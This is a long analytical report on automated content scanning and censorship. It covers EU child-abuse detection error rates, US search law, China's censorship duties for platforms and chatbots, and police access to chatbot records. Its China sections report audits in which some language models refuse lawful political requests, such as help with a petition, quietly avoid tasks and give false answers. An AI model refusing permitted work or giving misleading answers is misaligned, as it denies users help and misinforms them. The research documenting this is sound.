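| Company | Material covered by the figure | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
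|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Known images | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | A flag that a reviewer did not confirm |
| Yubo, a social app | New images and grooming | 20% | 13% | A flag on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | All detected abuse material | 0.32% | 0.12% | An item that Meta restored |

LinkedIn found only three items in two years, and Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

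Wrong flags were about 24 times as common at Yubo as at Google in 2024. The two services differ in other ways, but given the technology, one would expect a gap in this direction. Meta's figure looks the best but is the least informative to outsiders. Meta counts an error only if it reversed its decision, which it did for about 1,800 of the 76,900 items that users appealed in 2024. If a wrongly accused user was too ashamed to appeal, Meta counts the accusation as correct.

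The Commission cites an estimate that the chance of PhotoDNA matching an innocent picture to the list by accident is at most one in 50 billion. If Google's matching is anywhere near as precise, its ten errors in 2024 probably came from two sources that better software would not correct: pictures that did not belong on the list, or reviewers who disagreed with the decision to list a picture.

Thorn, an American organisation that makes detection software, says its classifier for new abuse images can reach 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 flags are right. The Commission treats this as equivalent to a false positive rate of 0.1%, but a false positive rate is the share of innocent pictures that the tool flags. Both figures can be true only if abuse images make up at least 9% of everything the tool examines.

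Abuse images are very rare in real messages. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of these items would produce 9.6 million false positives. Even if it also caught 26,000 real abuse images, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. At its estimated false-match rate, PhotoDNA would probably wrongly flag none of them.

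This calculation illustrates the scale of the base-rate problem, not any company's actual results. Nobody knows how many new abuse images Microsoft's users send, and a company can raise the threshold or run the classifier only on accounts it already suspects.

### What reached the police

NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell from 1.5 million in 2022 to 950,000 in 2024. Those from chat, messaging and email services fell much faster, from about 1,015,000 to 344,000. NCMEC attributes the fall partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. Over the same two years, reports of grooming rose from 7,691 to 106,069.

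Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and commissioner on child sexual abuse counted 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375 (48.3%) were not. The share that was not relevant was also about half in 2023, based on the BKA's total and the number of relevant reports given by the Bundestag (2025).

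The 48.3% measures how often this system sends German police something that turns out not to be a crime, which error rates of 0.12% or 0.54% do not measure. Critics of scanning sometimes mistake it for the software's error rate, but a picture can break a company's rules or American law without being a crime in Germany. Sweden also told the Commission that some of its reports did not involve crimes under Swedish law. The German figure includes reports about social media posts as well as private messages.

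Other countries' records are much worse. Poland told the Commission it had received 117 reports in 2023, while NCMEC's figures show 108,800 concerning Poland. Portugal supplied no report numbers for any year, and Spain supplied none after 2022.

The number of children whom scanning helped to identify is even less certain. Austria received 18,276 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and counted six children identified from such reports. Germany counted 19,344 child victims, but that total includes abuse with no connection to the internet. The Commission nevertheless writes that thousands of children "were identified in the reporting period" and that voluntary reporting appears to contribute significantly to protecting children. Thousands of children were identified, but these statistics don't show how many of them the police would have missed without scanning.

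The Commission admits that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the exception is proportionate, but adds that nothing indicates it is disproportionate. That is weak reassurance, since the companies also failed to say whether they had used the least intrusive technology or carried out the required privacy assessments. The new law requires better figures, but the Commission's next evaluation is not due until the end of January 2028, about two months before the exception expires.

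The 2026 lapse might produce better evidence sooner. If companies did stop scanning between April and July, police forces could compare how many children they identified from online reports in those months with how many they identified in the same months of 2025.

### Scanning before encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. The company cannot read the data on its servers, so it cannot check pictures there. It could put the software on the phone to check each picture before the phone encrypts it. If the picture matched, the phone would alert the company or send it a copy.

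Supporters of this idea say that it leaves the encryption intact. That is true of the mathematics, but people use encryption so that only the recipient learns what they wrote, and a phone that reports some messages to a third party defeats that purpose. In 2021, fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent modern public-key encryption, warned that attackers could study or exploit software on every phone. They also warned that a government could have other material added to the list. Users could not check for this because the codes are unreadable.

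In August 2021 Apple announced a limited version of such scanning, in which iPhones would check photographs against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software, NeuralHash, and found different pictures that produced the same code. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. The Commission's 2025 evaluation still lists NeuralHash among the tools in use.

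The temporary law excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning messages on the phone just before they are encrypted. France told the other governments that it was seriously concerned about this "very broad" wording, but voted for the law so that reports to the police could resume.

### Rescuing children and protecting everyone's messages

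Police and child-protection bodies argue that without scanning they would not learn of many crimes, because small children seldom report abuse and offenders do not report each other. According to the Bundestag's paper, a considerable part of German detection work already depends on NCMEC's reports. On the day Parliament rejected the extension, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. In a 2023 European Commission statement, the commissioner then responsible for home affairs said that "detection online saves children" and that every picture in circulation violates the child again.

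Fingerprint matching can stop known pictures from spreading with very few mistakes, and it sometimes leads police to a person who is abusing a child now. But pictures of a child whose abuse began last month are not in any database. To find that child from the messages alone, a platform needs classifiers or text analysis, so the most urgent cases depend on the most error-prone methods.

Generative AI makes this harder. NCMEC's reports involving it rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The fingerprint of a newly generated image isn't on any list, so platforms will probably rely more on classifiers. Police must then work out whether the child in the image exists, which leaves them less time to help children they know are real.

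The EU's data-protection authorities accept the aim of fighting child abuse, but they warned in 2022 that the Commission's proposal could become the basis for indiscriminate scanning of almost everyone's communications. A study for Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), found that the proposed duties were likely to benefit children but would violate some of users' fundamental rights. It also found that compulsory detection of new images and grooming would probably fail the proportionality test.

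Supporters reply that software that compares codes does not read people's messages, and that nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. This is a good argument for fingerprint matching, but it is much less persuasive for grooming detection, where the software flags a conversation and a moderator reads it. At Yubo, moderators took no action in 13% of cases.

Parliament's plan would scan fewer innocent people, and those scanned would be more likely to be offenders, so a larger share of the flags would be right. But police would have to suspect someone first, and they see much of the value of scanning in finding offenders whom nobody suspected. The Council's plan would still allow those offenders to be found, but it would let each company decide whether to scan. Neither side has the figures to show how many children its preferred rule would help.

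### When a company searches and the state receives the results

A European government would have great difficulty justifying in court the opening of every citizen's mail to look for evidence of crime. The temporary exception produces a similar result by permitting companies to search private messages. A company chooses whether to search, but once it has a verified suspicion it must report it "without delay" to the police or to an organisation such as NCMEC.

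American courts have dealt with this problem for decades. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company searches its own servers for its own reasons, the police may generally examine what the company has already seen. Congress requires companies to report abuse but not to look for it, partly because a court might treat companies that were required to search as agents of the government. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence because nobody had obtained a warrant.

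In the US case *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one picture attached to an email to a known abuse image. An analyst at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) then opened the email, that picture and three other attachments. An appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government or its agent, and that opening the email went beyond AOL's private search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four pictures, which nobody at Google or NCMEC opened. A police officer opened them without a warrant, and another appeals court ruled this unconstitutional. Two other appeals courts had accepted similar police viewings, on the ground that the police already knew almost exactly what a matched file contained. The US cases depended on whether a person had looked at the files, and when. For known images, European law mostly leaves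 those decisions to the companies.

An older Supreme Court case, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), fits the EU's exception more closely. Federal rules allowed railways to test some workers for drugs but did not require them to. The Court still treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles, encouraged the testing and wanted to share the results. The EU has done much the same for message scanning. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, so a private search that counts as a state search can still be lawful, but the state has to justify it.

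The preamble to the EU regulation states that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users, and that any such interference must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. European users therefore have a published law to challenge, which the targets of Birnhack and Elkin-Koren's "invisible handshake" lacked. In this respect the exception is more legitimate than the British and Israeli referrals.

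The regulation still leaves it unclear who is responsible for the scanning. It lifts the ban on examining messages but does not supply the separate legal ground that data-protection law requires, so each company has to find one. Microsoft and LinkedIn describe the scanning as public work and cite the ground for tasks in the public interest, although governments describe it as the companies' choice. Germany, whose police rely on the resulting reports, told the Commission that it could not supply its own statistics because there was no legal basis for voluntary detection.

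Scanning is voluntary for the company but not for the person who writes the message. She can complain to the company or a data-protection authority, or go to court. Google and Yubo, the two companies that reported separately on court complaints, recorded none in 2023 or 2024. Some users had no good case, and others may not have wanted to sue over such an accusation in public. Users whom a company reported without closing their accounts may never have known they had anything to contest.

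## China: censorship duties built into platforms and AI models

Since 2000, China has required online services to look for illegal content of every kind, including some political opinions. Since August 2023, a similar duty has covered what chatbots write. European law, by contrast, lets messaging companies decide whether to look for child abuse images.

### From the regulator to the moderator

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a Communist Party commission led by President Xi Jinping. Jufang Wang explains in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* that China's media regulators follow the directives of the Party's Publicity Department, whereas regulators in liberal democracies usually have some independence from the government.

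Private companies own all the major Chinese platforms, such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The state controls them through licences, duties and penalties. A platform needs a licence to carry news and may reprint it only from approved sources. The 2021 list of approved sources had 1,358 entries and dropped Caixin, one of China's best-known investigative outlets. Since about 2014, officials have insisted that platforms bear "primary responsibility" for what their users post.

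The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended with effect from 1 January 2026, turns this principle into specific steps. According to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a service that lets people post or send messages must require users to give their real identities. If it discovers content prohibited by any law or regulation, it must stop the content from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. It cannot wait for a complaint, whereas an Indian platform risks its legal protection only after an official notifies it. Because the company knows the author's identity, its report could start a police case.

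A platform that fails in these duties faces a fine of up to RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are "exceptionally severe". The old maximum was one-twentieth of that, according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). A company as large as WeChat's owner could easily pay the fine and has more to fear from the other penalties. The authorities can close an app or revoke a business licence, and can fine the responsible managers up to RMB 1 million each.

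Broad prohibitions bar users from endangering the nation's "security, reputation, or interests" and from spreading false information that disrupts economic or social order. Rules in force since March 2020 also cover "negative" content, such as scenes of cruelty that make people uncomfortable, as China Law & Practice's *Provisions on Ecosystem Governance for Cyber Information and Content* (2020) shows. The same rules include a category of content that the state encourages people to produce and share, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes Into Effect*.

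The 2020 rules require platforms to review posts and comments, screen content in real time and deal with rumours. A service with hundreds of millions of users can do this only if keyword filters or classifiers pick out suspect posts and staff check the doubtful ones. Wang found in interviews with executives that platforms generally don't moderate posts by media organisations and government accounts, although keyword filters still cover them, so moderation falls mainly on ordinary users.

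### Why companies remove more than officials ask for

A Chinese platform is liable to a person defamed in a post only if it fails to act on a notice, much as in Europe. But regulators may punish the platform simply for hosting a banned political post, and the Cybersecurity Law contains no fine for deleting too much.

The calculation in the India example also explains this effect. The platform there removed anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. If the cost of wrongly leaving a post up rose twentyfold, as the maximum Chinese fine did, the platform would remove anything with more than about a 0.05% chance. Vague wording makes that threshold easy to reach, because a moderator can seldom be sure that no official will think a joke harms the nation's reputation.

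In June 2026 China announced rules banning 11 online activities, with the stated aim of curbing rumours and cyberbullying. Zheng (2026), in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, reports that around the same time, cyber police punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. Moderators who hear of such a case have good reason to delete jokes about officials.

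Wang notes, however, that WeChat and Weibo often allow posts that challenge official accounts, at least for a while, whether intentionally or not. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that harsh criticism of the government often stayed online, while posts that could help people organise tended to disappear. A government can learn from complaints, and a platform without any would probably bore its users. Nobody has published a count of removals that went beyond what officials wanted, and one would be hard to produce because the published rules do not define the limit.

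### Selling public opinion to officials

Chinese government offices also pay companies to tell them what people are saying. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that this business, called "public opinion monitoring", employs tens of thousands of people. At the end of 2021, Cate Cadell of the *Washington Post* described documents for more than 300 government projects that included software to collect data on foreign targets from sources such as Twitter and Facebook. People's Daily Online, an arm of the Party's main newspaper, had won dozens of projects from police, courts and Party organisations. Like the American purchasing records, these documents show what agencies ordered but not how they used it.

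OpenAI has caught some apparent surveillance vendors using ChatGPT. In February 2025 it reported that it had banned accounts that used the chatbot to debug code and write sales pitches for a monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user who wanted help with a plan for software, supposedly for a government client, that would search X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content.

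These reports are good evidence that people are trying to build and sell such tools, but they do not establish that a Chinese agency bought one or that any of the tools worked, and vendors tend to exaggerate. OpenAI also competes with Chinese AI companies. It can see only what its own users type, so a developer who runs an open model on a private computer would not appear in its reports.

### A leaked dataset and an Australian study

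In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags content the government might consider sensitive. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt Party member, and a plea for help against police officers who were extorting money from business owners. According to Global Voices, the dataset contains 38 content categories, some as ordinary as sport, and instructions for ranking content.

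A keyword filter would miss much of this material because a complaint about the police may not contain any forbidden words. A language model can recognise the subject whatever words the author uses, at a scale that would otherwise take thousands of human readers.

Nobody has established who made the dataset. It seems mainly meant for sorting material about public opinion, so either a monitoring company or a platform's moderation department could have made it. The dataset does not show whether anyone used the finished system on live posts, how often the system was wrong or what happened to the posts it flagged. Officials might have wanted to delete the complaint about extortion, investigate the officers, or both.

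The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is a think tank that the Australian government set up and partly funds. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) argues that AI is turning China's system of control into a "precision instrument" for managing its population. ASPI also tested how language models respond to images, and the Human Rights Foundation lists as a key finding that Chinese models censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text. The claim about precision is harder to support than the finding about the models, because it requires evidence of how often the system hits its intended targets, which the leaked dataset does not provide.

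In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), ASPI analyst Fergus Ryan goes further and describes the state's use of generative AI as "gaslighting". That term is his interpretation, and it fits a chatbot that gives false answers about real events better than it fits one that declines to answer.

### Filing and testing a chatbot

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main duties. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Providers must use lawful training data, and screen or retrain their models to prevent illegal answers. If a service could influence public opinion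 or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before release.

By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The Chinese rules cover services for the general public, whereas the American government's conditions on models' answers apply to models it buys.

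China's cybersecurity standards committee specified the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company must sample each source of training text and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. When tested on samples from these lists, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

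The second limit discourages a company from making its chatbot refuse every question about China. The company does best if the chatbot answers such questions in an approved way. The Cybersecurity Law sets no similar limit on wrongful removals by platforms.

The CAC also checks models after release. Pan and Xu cite its report on a campaign from April to July 2025, during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

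### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for most models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

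Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM.

Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English to test whether Chinese text in the training data explained the gap. Models refused somewhat less often in English, but a model's country of origin mattered much more than the language. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap. ChatGLM may have refused so few questions because the version tested predated the Interim Measures, or because it came from a university. Pan and Xu acknowledge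 that the results do not prove the regulations caused the refusals. Seven of their nine models also date from 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a better control. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese and four American models produced these refusal rates in English:

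| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. The task was otherwise identical, so a general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain the difference. Concern for the user might explain part of it, since organising a petition in China can be dangerous. The American models also refused more often when the activity was in China, even though no Chinese regulator had required it.

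Liu and colleagues also separated criticism from organisation. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to express opposition to it without organising anyone. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found on social media. But 42% is still a high refusal rate for criticism alone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that completed the task correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. This is the best evidence that companies restrict more speech than the state's priorities would require, although it concerns chatbots and not the removal of posts.

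Censorship can affect even questions that are hardly political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

A simple count of refusals can understate or overstate censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the Chinese-language answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. In a separate comparison of harmful political and non-political requests, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on politics could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two American models.

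Other audits help distinguish censorship from caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political topics, but political censorship accounted for part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six Chinese models it tested failed a benchmark of only ten questions on Taiwan's sovereignty. The problem also occurs outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused very often when questioned in Russian, though some apparent refusals occurred because a model did not know the politician it was asked about.

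Censorship can spread further when it is built into a model than when the company's service applies it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Such a filter affects only people who use that service. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites research that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. Anyone who downloads the model gets these weights, so a foreign company that builds a product on it may pass on the censorship without knowing.

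### State media in models built abroad

A model trained by a foreign company can still pick up Chinese propaganda, because it learns from text on the open web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in six linked studies. It compares a public collection of training text with more than 700,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share reached nearly 24%.

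Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a company could not remove most of this material by blocking official sites.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons in Chinese. Other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The original model described China as an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democratic country.

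Nine research assistants compared a commercial model's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version of GPT-3.5's answers more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free.

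The experiment on Llama shows that state-scripted text can have this effect, but not how much of the slant in commercial models comes from that text, because the companies do not disclose their training data. People who write in Chinese may also view the government more favourably for reasons unrelated to propaganda. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern, with even more memorised state text. Better models have not solved the problem and may reproduce their sources more faithfully.

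Languages with little text online are more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China, though this figure counts the state media of all governments. Censorship adds to the imbalance by removing opposing views before a model can learn from them. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

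This can happen without any Chinese official contacting an American company. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but governments now have a reason to seek it. A user who objects to an answer has no government order to challenge, and the company may not know which documents shaped the answer.

### Published laws and unpublished directives

The Chinese government justifies these controls on grounds of security, social stability and law. The Cybersecurity Law's stated aims include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' lawful rights. The law also contains a promise of the "lawful, orderly, and free flow of network information". It requires platforms to accept complaints and provides for disciplinary action against officials who abuse their power.

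Some enforcement serves purposes that most governments share. In August 2026 the CAC announced action against more than 1,840 livestreaming accounts. Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator penalizes over 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreaming* (2026) reports that platforms shut one down because minors had taken part. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and unlikely to choose cases that embarrass the regulator, but the harm to children is real. The duty to delete content harmful to minors, however, also covers content that harms the nation's "reputation", and the law gives political speech no extra protection. The stability argument is also weak for petitions and peaceful rallies in support of the government, which Chinese models often refused to help with.

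China is more open about its censorship rules than one might expect. Its laws name the regulator, the duties of companies, such as deleting prohibited content, and the fines they may face if they don't comply. The British government, by contrast, will not say how many posts its officials refer to platforms.

Publicity also requires that people can work out from the published rules what they may say, and nobody can do that from a ban on harming the nation's interests. Officials often set the real limits in instructions they do not publish. Waight and colleagues used a set of 530,694 newspaper articles that appeared because of central government directives, which suggests that such instructions are routine for the press. China Digital Times, an American website, has collected leaked directives for years, but a leak shows only what one office ordered at one time.

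The government has a practical reason for this secrecy. A public order not to mention a protest would publicize the protest, and a published list of banned words would help people avoid them. But this reasoning cannot justify a secret ban on discussing a public event, because that ban works only if people do not know what they are missing. Such a ban fails Immanuel Kant's test, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public.

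The public can still react to what the leadership publishes. China Digital Times' *Meeting the Challenge of the Internet by Banning All Online Criticism* (2026) collects responses to a speech on internet governance that Xi gave to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in November 2025. Chatbot users have less to react to. Someone whose post is deleted knows what it said, but a chatbot user who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist may never suspect that a rule affected the answer.

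## Chatbots: government demands for user records and control over answers

In democracies, police want records of what users typed into chatbots, and the US government, as a large customer, sets conditions on what models answer. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

### What a provider can hand over

A chatbot provider may hold months of conversation in which someone works through an illness, a divorce or a political doubt, whereas a social network mostly holds what people chose to show others and a search engine holds short queries. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of these records among companies, academics and campaigners. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the group that providers may also keep what their systems have inferred about a user.

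AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, can access more information than chatbots. An agent connected to someone's email, work messages or browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. Some of that material belongs to other people, who never chose to use the agent.

Governments can obtain only what a company has kept and can link to a person. How long a company stores chats therefore affects what the police can demand. Companies have reasons to store them, including personalisation and safety checks.

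### From a known user to whoever typed a prompt

Most requests start with a known person or account. American police can use a subpoena to get a name or an email address, but they usually need a search warrant for the conversations. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre, concludes that prompts and replies both count as the "contents" of communications under the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on stored messages. It is still unsettled whether the Constitution also protects them, according to *Old Doctrines New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. OpenAI's policy for government requests (2026) also allows it to disclose data without a legal order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

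In a reverse search, investigators start with a prompt and try to find out who typed it. The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, which became public in October 2025, was for a search of this kind. Homeland Security Investigations, which also compiled the reports on student protesters, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that shared child abuse images. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. heise online's *Precedent* reports that in one prompt he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another prompt had produced verses about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

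The agents used these texts to get a warrant from a federal court in Maine. The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account and hand over the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. Abdalla says the request helped solve the case, though the spreadsheet's contents are not public.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited because the agents already had good grounds to suspect the person who wrote the prompts, and hardly anyone else could have received the same long replies. She contrasts it with a warrant for everyone who searched Google for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza courier.

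A warrant for a common prompt would expose far more people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in 100,000 of them asked how to avoid immigration agents at a protest, a warrant for everyone who asked would cover 8,000 people. AI could widen the search further, because a language model can search stored chats for a meaning, such as hostility to ICE, as well as for exact words. The base-rate problem would then apply to private conversations. No warrant for a search by meaning appears to have become public.

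OpenAI's policy requires officials to identify the account clearly, but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a prompt many people had typed. She also asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant aimed at protest, or one with a gag order that kept users from learning of it. EFF reports that ICE has withdrawn some subpoenas for the identities of social media users after the users or the platforms objected, so her concern is reasonable.

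### How often governments ask

The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and from periodic reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

| Company and period | Account details | Conversations | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |
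| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose elevenfold in 18 months, but they still amount to only about one per million weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations and one of the ten emergency requests. Those 62 disclosures covered 84 accounts, so none of them can have been a reverse search that exposed thousands of people. The number of accounts is therefore more useful than the number of requests, but OpenAI's summary for 2026 gives only the number of requests.

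Anthropic supplied data for the two requests for conversations and for seven of the 20 requests for account details. It promises to tell users about requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. National security demands are much harder to assess because Anthropic publishes their number a year late and only as a range. For 2024 the range was "0-99", which could mean none.

### When the company calls the police

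Companies also search conversations themselves and report some users. They must report child abuse material. American law allows but does not require them to disclose threats of violence, and only in an emergency, so each company sets its own threshold for reporting threats.

OpenAI reports threats to other people but not users' talk of harming themselves, according to the Chinese technology outlet APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* ("The first person arrested because AI called the police", 2026). The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users, and he counts two reports to police within six weeks. In one case, the company was judging a user's alleged threat against its own chief executive. In the other, police in Florida charged a woman with a second-degree felony after she told Claude about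 violent ideas, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

APPSO's case is better documented, because it relies on the *Palm Beach Post* and an arrest warrant. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida kept contacting his girlfriend from temporary phone numbers after she left him in March 2026. He also told ChatGPT that he would kill her before the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers outside her gym and shooting her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent her, judged the threat credible and arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, with an electronic ankle monitor for the first two.

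This is about as strong a case for reporting as one could expect, because he named a victim, a place and a date, and his texts gave the police evidence from outside the chat. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Its staff had considered doing so but decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then relaxed its rule so that it could report users who had not stated a target, a method and a time.

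OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Governments sent it 146 requests for conversations in the first six months of the year, so OpenAI may now bring conversations to the police more often than the police ask for them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the referrals. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

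The number of wrongful reports is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 800 million users are planning an attack. Software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the others would produce 900 correct flags and about 8,000 wrong ones. Human reviewers presumably discard most of the wrong flags, but they may not be able to tell a plan from a crime novel or from someone venting. A wrong report could bring armed officers to someone's door, and a foreign student could also face questions about their visa.

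As with removal orders in India, the company has an incentive to be too cautious. A missed attack can bring it lawsuits and terrible publicity, whereas a mistaken report mostly harms the user. The therapist's duty to warn, which APPSO discusses, is an imperfect comparison. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court required therapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone. If users expect to be reported, some of those who most need to talk will stop confiding in the chatbot.

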